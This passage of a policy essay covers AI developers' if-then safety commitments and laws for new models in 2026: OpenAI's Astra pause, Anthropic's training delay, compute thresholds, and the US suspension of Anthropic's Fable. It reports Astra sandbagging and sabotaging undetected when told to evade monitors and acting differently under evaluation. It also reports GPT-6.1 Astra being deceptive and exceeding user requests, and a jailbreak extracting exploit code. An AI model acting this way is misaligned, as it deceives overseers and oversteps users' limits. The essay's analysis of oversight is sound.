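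The threshold caused the next slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI was applying the buffer, since it acted before it was sure Astra had these abilities. It isolated the model more strictly, encrypted its weights, monitored all of its work as an agent, and suspended any activity that didn't yet meet the new rules. A significant number were still on hold 11 days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber concerns.

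OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every step and passed anything suspicious to more sophisticated automated investigators, which could alert staff. If staff couldn't establish within half an hour that a serious alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

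By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical, but that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, with tempting targets that the models were not supposed to attack. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went after them in 56% of trials and Astra never did.

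OpenAI released Astra two days later. It went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying customers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI let only a small group of testers use it for the most advanced cyber work, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

One safeguard had become less reliable. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before acting. Its *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was more inclined to break rules in ordinary use. Transformer, a publication about AI, was less reassured, noting that Astra was also remarkably aware of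 when it was being evaluated and might be behaving well in order to pass.

The same capability level would have had a different consequence under the framework's original terms. As Karnofsky summarised them in 2024, OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk was still critical. In 2026 OpenAI classified Astra by its capabilities and then assessed whether the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Both approaches left the decision to OpenAI, and they may not conflict, since strong safeguards could also have lowered Astra's rating under the old terms.

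Four weeks later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company's head of safety systems said the model was highly deceptive and willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) also mentions its failures on honesty. These faults concern the model's behaviour, so a capability threshold doesn't explain the decision. OpenAI had announced in August that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it seems to have applied that standard here.

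### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic intervened earlier in a model's life, by delaying the training of its next model. Its chief executive, Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November in a sequel to his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), as reported by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The first essay, in September, had called for slower progress across the industry so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

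The delay applied to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Anthropic moved it from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had set a higher standard for the next generation and did not yet meet it. This resembles an if-then commitment triggered by the start of a new generation rather than by a capability test. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

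Six weeks of delay may have gained very little time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic stopped only pretraining, so its other research could continue.

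The group was more interested in another measure from the same essay, Anthropic's plan to experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was accelerating its own development, the waits would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Repeating the wait slows every step of development because each model helps to build the next.

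These estimates come from one group's model with very uncertain inputs, and they measure only lost time. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to improve security and alignment, and a commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. If the next model is harder to steal, the delay may have been worthwhile even if it barely slowed anything.

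### What the commitments changed

The commitments most clearly affected the safeguards on new models. Anthropic had its filters ready for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI gave Astra stronger refusals, more monitoring and restricted access. Both companies had written down the dangerous capability years before they built the model, and both put the safeguards in place before release. This is good evidence for the part of the recurring-window argument that was already strongest. The companies might have added safeguards without a written policy, since they also had reputations and customers to protect, but Anthropic's account of having to hire and build for ASL-3 suggests that the written commitment helped.

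The commitments had less influence over how companies conduct their own research. OpenAI did tighten its internal security because of the Critical threshold, but its biggest changes began with the accidental break-in at Hugging Face, which the threshold had done nothing to prevent. The break-in persuaded the company to monitor its own experiments properly. These improvements should outlast the model that prompted them, because later models will train in the same isolated systems under the same monitors, so some of what carries over makes the next generation safer.

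None of this changed whether companies build frontier models or which companies do. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and it restarted its large training run before it released Astra. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for an improved model. Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January.

### Self-grading and changing terms

A company with an if-then commitment usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, because its moral concerns conflict with its financial interests. Karpf points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Amodei had compared METR's outside monitoring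 of Anthropic to bank supervision, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

In the companies' defence, they have sometimes judged themselves harshly. OpenAI put one product in the highest risk category while preparing to sell shares, and abandoned another a few weeks before its planned release. Outsiders also have some role. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, has been able to request outside review of the company's Risk Reports. But the public is more likely to hear about a harsh assessment than a lenient one. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

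Amodei now wants the law to require outside testing and to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Lifland supports both ideas and agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models. But he expects judgements about risk to be disputed whoever makes them, because the science of assessing it is so immature. Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests would be just as ambiguous to a government official, though the official would have no share in the company's profits.

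The companies can also change the terms. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, some with only minor edits. The most awkward change was to a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it would have obliged the company to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

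Anthropic replaced some of what it removed. It had already promised sabotage risk reports for future models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and published one for Opus 4.6. The Risk Reports now cover similar topics. Its general argument for revision is also reasonable. Karnofsky described the early commitments as prototypes that might look ill-conceived within a year or two.

Even so, quick revision helps only if the company revising the rule wants it to work. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed references to cyber operations, which the company had been assessing but had not made a formal risk category. Williams and Freund guess that Anthropic no longer considered them likely to cause a catastrophe. Six months later, OpenAI was holding back training partly because of a model's cyber abilities. Either company could have been right about the danger, but a government relying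 on Anthropic's policy to address it would have lost that protection without a say.

### Competitors who do not pause

A company that pauses may fall behind its competitors. Axios compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone slow down but does better by continuing, whether or not the others pause. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, makes a similar point about countries as well as companies, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow down together.

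In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI announced its pauses only days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Two weeks later Anthropic was more conciliatory, writing in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that some of its leaders had signed a letter calling for more coordination. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", along with serious preventive controls to make use of the extra time.

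OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much by pausing. It still released Astra in early September, and a better model in November. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and stay ahead, but it can't pause for a year. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, which would require an agreement with China.

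Escape clauses are one way to handle competition. Karnofsky suggested that a company might reserve the right to drop its commitments if a developer that had made none was close to overtaking it. Such a clause makes it safer to sign up, but the commitments then lapse just when racing is most dangerous. The clause also depends on the company's judgement of what its competitors are about to do.

A shared threshold would be better, and OpenAI proposed one on the day that Amodei's second essay appeared. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the two together. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show adequate safeguards, and the next limit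 would then apply. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry, based on general ability rather than a specific danger such as help with weapons.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor would have a lower one. Perplexity is easy to compute and requires no judgement about whether a novice could make a weapon, so it avoids much of the ambiguity that made Anthropic's thresholds fail.

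Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push companies toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards. OpenAI used that method for o1, so a limit on perplexity, like SB 1047's compute threshold, could miss that kind of progress.

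## Laws that apply to new models

A company can amend its safety policy within days of finding that a new model doesn't fit it, but a legislature can't change a law that quickly, so the law has to describe models that nobody has built yet. Legislators have done this by specifying an amount of training computation, setting a cut-off date, and attaching duties to the release or modification of a model. Most laws on frontier models combine these methods.

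### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is practical because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross it. Training a standard language model takes roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learns from. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula and another based on the number, speed and running time of the chips, and they allow an error of 30%.

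SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was a bet on how fast that total would grow. If the largest models start at C₀ and grow by a factor of g each year, they reach a threshold C* after

t = ln(C*/C₀) / ln g

years. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and growth at about 4.5 times a year. This gives t = ln 5 / ln 4.5, or about 1.1 years, so the largest models should have crossed the line around April 2024, two months after Scott Wiener introduced the bill. If compute had only tripled each year, they would have taken about 18 months.

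The actual crossing seems to have come later. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 passed 10^26. The first model that outside estimates put clearly over the threshold was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4. The same estimates put Grok 3 at four or five times the threshold, which is what the formula predicts for spring 2025, so the growth rate was about right. But the formula assumes smooth growth, whereas companies train very large models only occasionally, and Grok 3 raised the highest known training compute well past the threshold in a single jump.

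The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 was already above it, so the threshold was not limited to the next generation of models. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because companies reserve computing power in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate how much a model will use before the main training run begins. Officials can therefore learn about a model months before it exists, which is about as early as the recurring-window argument could require.

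President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10^26, and California's SB 53 returned to it. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a federal bill did the same in 2026. The threshold has stayed in use longer than most of the models legislators had in mind when they first chose it.

### Cut-off dates

The AI Act also sets different deadlines for new and old models. Developers must comply from the start for any general-purpose model that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, but they have until August 2027 for models already on the market before then. They don't have to retrain an old model where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify what they leave undone.

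In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the "Digital Omnibus". It postponed the main rules for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, because their uses can seriously affect safety or rights, to December 2027 or August 2028. It also gave providers of existing products that generate text, images, audio or video until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. But the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models stayed the same, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendments did not defer any of the duties on such models.

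Companies retire most of these models within two years, so by August 2027 the provision will probably matter mainly for models that people can download. It is a small concession, since it spares companies from documenting products they are about to retire.

The rules for high-risk systems are more lenient. Systems already on the market when their rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company can keep selling new copies of an exempt system. This gives companies an incentive to leave old designs alone. The incentive would be weak for frontier models but could be strong for hospital or factory software.

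A rule's starting date also means little until somebody can enforce the rule. In December 2025, Open Future complained in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had come out under the new rules without a meaningful public summary of their training data, which the Act requires. GPT-5.2 reached the EU market the same week. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission could start imposing fines. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

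Other developers were also late. When the power to impose fines took effect, AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 published summaries and 20 missing ones (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Even if a standing rule covers a model from its first day, it may produce nothing until the model is nearly obsolete.

### When a changed model counts as new

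If a company trains last year's model for another month on mathematics and releases it under a new name, it is still the same model under the AI Act. The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison, summarizes the rule for the developer's own later work as "never a new model".

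The Commission chose this broad definition because developers constantly compress models, merge them and train one on another's output, which makes it hard to tell one model from the next. The definition also prevents a developer from escaping its duties by calling a release a minor update, since it must keep assessing risks throughout the model's life, and more thoroughly before important decisions. But a release that is far more capable than the last one doesn't require a new notification if both come from the same pre-training run.

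The definition also has an odd consequence for legacy models. Their later deadline applies throughout their lifecycle, so a 2026 release developed from a model that was on the market before August 2025 would seem to have until August 2027 to comply, however much its developer had improved it.

A different test applies when a company modifies another developer's model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. The company's duties then cover only the modification. But they apply immediately, with no grace period until 2027, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*.

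The one-third limit is high. Industry observers cited by Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that post-training, which covers everything after pre-training, took 10 to 20% of a model's total compute, equal to 11 to 25% of the compute used for pre-training. A company that gave somebody else's model an upgrade like o1's would therefore probably have stayed under the limit.

OpenAI declares in its filings that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is not a modification of an earlier model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) makes the same declaration about that model, released in April 2026. Two releases whose version numbers suggest minor updates are therefore separate models in law, though they came out a little over four months apart. Each summary also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", without listing them. AIAL found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna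 but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might have been late or might have regarded Sol as a continuation of an earlier model, but outsiders can't tell which without information about the pre-training runs.

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers, among other things, the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with large revenues must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

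SB 53 lets each large developer decide what counts as "substantially modified", but the developer must explain how it decides in its published safety framework and follow that framework. This is more flexible than the EU's test, because a developer could count a big gain in ability as a substantial modification even if the gain took little computation. But a developer could also write a definition that its own updates rarely meet. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties for new and substantially modified models from January 2027. Governor Hochul's amendments brought it close to California's law, so developers will probably have much the same freedom there.

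Both approaches would be hard to apply to a model that kept learning while people used it. In the EU it would remain one model indefinitely, and the regulator would depend on the developer's continuing assessments to notice what had changed. In California there might never be a distinct new version to report on. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if all the computation used to run such a model counted as training, nearly any popular model would eventually cross a compute threshold.

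### The o1 problem

A compute threshold works well only if dangerous abilities require a lot of training compute. When lawmakers first adopted such thresholds, the standard view was that pre-training accounted for roughly 99% of training compute. OpenAI's o1 weakened the assumption because its gains in mathematics and coding came largely from post-training that taught it to reason.

o1 also performed better when it had more time to think. The computation that a model uses to answer a question is called inference compute, and a training threshold ignores it altogether. The same model, with the same training total, can be much more capable for a customer who pays for longer reasoning.

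Smaller models made the gap more obvious. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, which SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered, and o3-mini, which matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months. By the crossing formula, a method that achieves the same ability with a tenth of the compute keeps a developer below the threshold for another ln 10 / ln 4.5 years, or about 18 months, which is four or five generations at the current pace.

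The rules for counting compute can widen the gap. Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it on a larger model's output. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate private training data, including data the developer discards, but exclude the computation used to train the larger model. They also exclude failed experiments whose only benefit was what the staff learned. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought lawmakers would find such questions difficult. The Commission's answers are reasonable, but another jurisdiction could just as reasonably choose different ones, and the same model would then be covered in one place and exempt in another.

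Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, feared that the whole approach would soon fail. Leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs. If progress came from reasoning methods instead, Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier in more varied ways, which would stop regulators from finding the important models by watching a few firms buy chips.

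Pre-training has continued since then, apart from the brief pauses of 2026. If compute has kept growing at 4.5 times a year since GPT-4, today's largest models use more than 50 times the compute set by California's threshold. The true figure is unknown, but even Ball and Ramakrishnan, who criticize compute thresholds, expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold set in 2025.

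The o1 problem is therefore worst when the threshold is just above the existing frontier, which is where a law aimed at the next generation has to put it. The problem fades as the frontier advances.

### Thresholds that cover ordinary models

A fixed compute threshold covers too many models once the frontier is far above it. If a company's largest training run is k times smaller than the leader's, and both grow by a factor of g each year, the company crosses the threshold ln k / ln g years after the leader. At 4.5 times a year, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute crosses about a year and a half later, and one with a hundredth about three years later. The leaders probably passed the EU's threshold in late 2022, so companies with a hundredth of their compute would have reached it in late 2025.

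*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. That would burden small developers, and a regulator short of technical staff would have to give each model less attention.

An amendment to SB 1047 was meant to prevent this by limiting the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. As computing gets cheaper, training with 10^26 FLOP eventually costs less than that, and the cost test then exempts the cheaper models. But the test also makes the o1 problem worse, because a cheap, efficient model would be exempt even if it crossed the compute threshold.

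Raising the compute threshold exempts ordinary models, but also small, efficient ones that may be dangerous. Lowering it covers those models but adds many harmless ones. No single threshold can avoid both errors, because compute no longer reliably indicates how dangerous a model is.

### A first screen

Supporters of thresholds can accept most of this. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and would use the threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. She would combine it with tests for dangerous capabilities, checks for significant changes after training, and a power to update the criteria. She would also consider how a developer releases a model and how widely people use it.

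Under the EU's AI Act, the underlying legal test is whether a model matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will move as capabilities increase. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it meets the test. The developer can rebut this with evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model is not among the most advanced. It can't rely on its safeguards to do so, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. In principle, the EU could therefore exempt an ordinary model above the threshold and still cover a model like o1-mini below it.

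Both remedies require officials to examine models one at a time. Designation is also slow. A developer's duties begin only once the Commission has informed it, and by then the model may be in wide use. The developer can ask for reassessment after six months, when it may well have replaced the model. Caputo predicted that the number would matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an office with few staff needs a simple way to decide where to look.

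The harm done by a compute threshold's mistakes depends on what the law requires of the companies it covers. Under SB 53, a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP mainly has to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents, so covering it unnecessarily does little harm. The same mistake would do much more harm under a law that required a licence or a long delay before release.

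The EU can update the threshold fairly easily when it falls behind. The Commission can change the number by itself, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, which they can extend to six. To keep the threshold within a factor of ten of the frontier, the Commission would need to update it about every 18 months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and in August De Mooy still gave the figure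 as 10^25.

Being able to revise a rule in a few months doesn't mean anyone will. Part of the difficulty, Bertuzzi notes, is that companies also want legal predictability, and a number that changes with every generation of models gives them less of it.

California's SB 53 makes it harder to revise which models it covers than an earlier proposal would have. *SB 1047* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) describes an amendment that would have let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and the legislature decides whether to make them. The department must favour definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. These criteria suit compute thresholds and would make it hard to recommend a test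 of what the model can do.

Capability tests avoid the o1 problem because they measure ability directly, however the developer achieved it. But a developer can't test a model before training it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous properties will probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Experts also disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to detect them. If a law applied only after a model failed a test, officials would have no reason to look for danger before it had appeared.

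California's SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers, and requires large developers among them to set their own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and describe the safeguards they will apply. A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the state can enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary if-then commitment. The developer may still weaken its thresholds if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

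## The US government's review of new models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government took one company's newest models offline and held back another's, although neither California's SB 53 nor any federal law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model.

### The June executive order

The administration became concerned in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to such a model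 for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".

On paper, the review is a standing rule triggered by a capability test, and it applies before a model has any users. But developers don't have to take part, and the order expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. Trump could hardly have gone further on his own. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that a binding scheme would need a statutory basis, and the order invokes no statute.

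An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it for fear of stifling innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Judging by how long METR's evaluations take, 30 days is probably enough to find a problem but may not be enough to fix it. The Brennan Center could not tell what would happen if officials and the developer still disagreed after 30 days.

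Just Security notes that the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, and that the order sets no date by which anyone else must get it. A developer and the government could agree to keep the model among those partners indefinitely. Press reports wrongly described the 30 days as a review before public release.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, long before the agencies' tests were due. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public with heavy safeguards and gave Mythos, which had fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. US officials were among the testers who spent weeks trying to break Fable's safeguards before the release.

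Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around those safeguards. Their prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had tried unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pause the release.

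At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model without a licence, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Fable had been public for three days, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

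The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are quick to issue because the department doesn't have to publish a proposed rule or invite comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called this letter the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

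Whether the letter was lawful depends largely on whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. An Anthropic engineer who handles the model's weights plausibly receives the technology, but a customer only sends a prompt and gets an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to call the customer's access a release, and adds that officials had long treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

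The government could reply that customers can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. But people can also, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, and the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The letter was also odd because it applied to foreigners from every country but cited a regulation on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China.

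Rozenshtein found the authority more plausible because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, such as those containing information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign access would also require showing that Anthropic's filters didn't work. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the letter in court on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls. If the government can impose a restriction overnight and settle within three weeks, it may seldom have to defend the restriction in court.

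The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that the company had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government has published nothing to contradict it.

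Mythos returned before Fable, although it had weaker safeguards. On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, as Albergotti and Smith reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Officials evidently cared about who had the model as well as what it could do. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

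Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around safeguards), and computing power for joint research. These promises may matter more than the classifier because they also apply to later models.

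Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably have scored low on the first measure, if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things.

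### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to offer it at first only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. Officials, who were still building their testing framework, cited security concerns but invoked no legal power. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was below the company's Critical threshold for cyber abilities.

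OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems, but the company accepted the limits as the best route to a wide release within weeks. The administration approved a wide release on 8 July.

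OpenAI accepted a delay of about two weeks and gave up some control over who its first customers were. It described the arrangement as voluntary, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the Anthropic letter was an implicit threat to every other developer. That argument is hard to dismiss, because OpenAI had seen a competitor lose its two newest models two weeks earlier. OpenAI's cooperation is therefore weak evidence of whether companies would accept such requests from a government that had never forced a developer to comply.

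### The secret framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House declined to publish it. Developers who have worked with the government may know how the framework operates, but their customers and most of Congress do not.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test could show attackers what to look for. But De Mooy notes that for decades American export rules stated which encryption key lengths brought a product under control, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She argues that officials could likewise publish which cyber abilities trigger a review of a model. She would also set a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a stated legal power. In her view, the GPT-5.6 case left it unclear when the review period starts, what justifies an extension and what happens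 when the period ends.

Secrecy also weakens the recurring-window argument, which assumes that governments learn from one model how to regulate the next. The administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to stop publishing its assessments. The NSA may still learn a great deal from each review, but legislators can't base a statute on results they haven't seen.

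### A working off switch or an abuse of power

Before June, it was unclear whether the US government could take a popular AI model off the market. *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) says, "The off switch is now confirmed." The government acted three days after Fable's release, and Anthropic complied in a few hours. This speed undercuts the claim that governments are too slow to deal with new models. Transformer accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears.

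Even so, Transformer considers this "the worst version" of a licensing system, because officials acted after the release, with no formal tests and no agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It thinks every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so a government that applied the same standard to all of them would stop nearly every new release. But in its protest against the ban, Anthropic repeated its view that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent statutory process. Two days before the letter, Amodei had also called for mandatory testing by outsiders.

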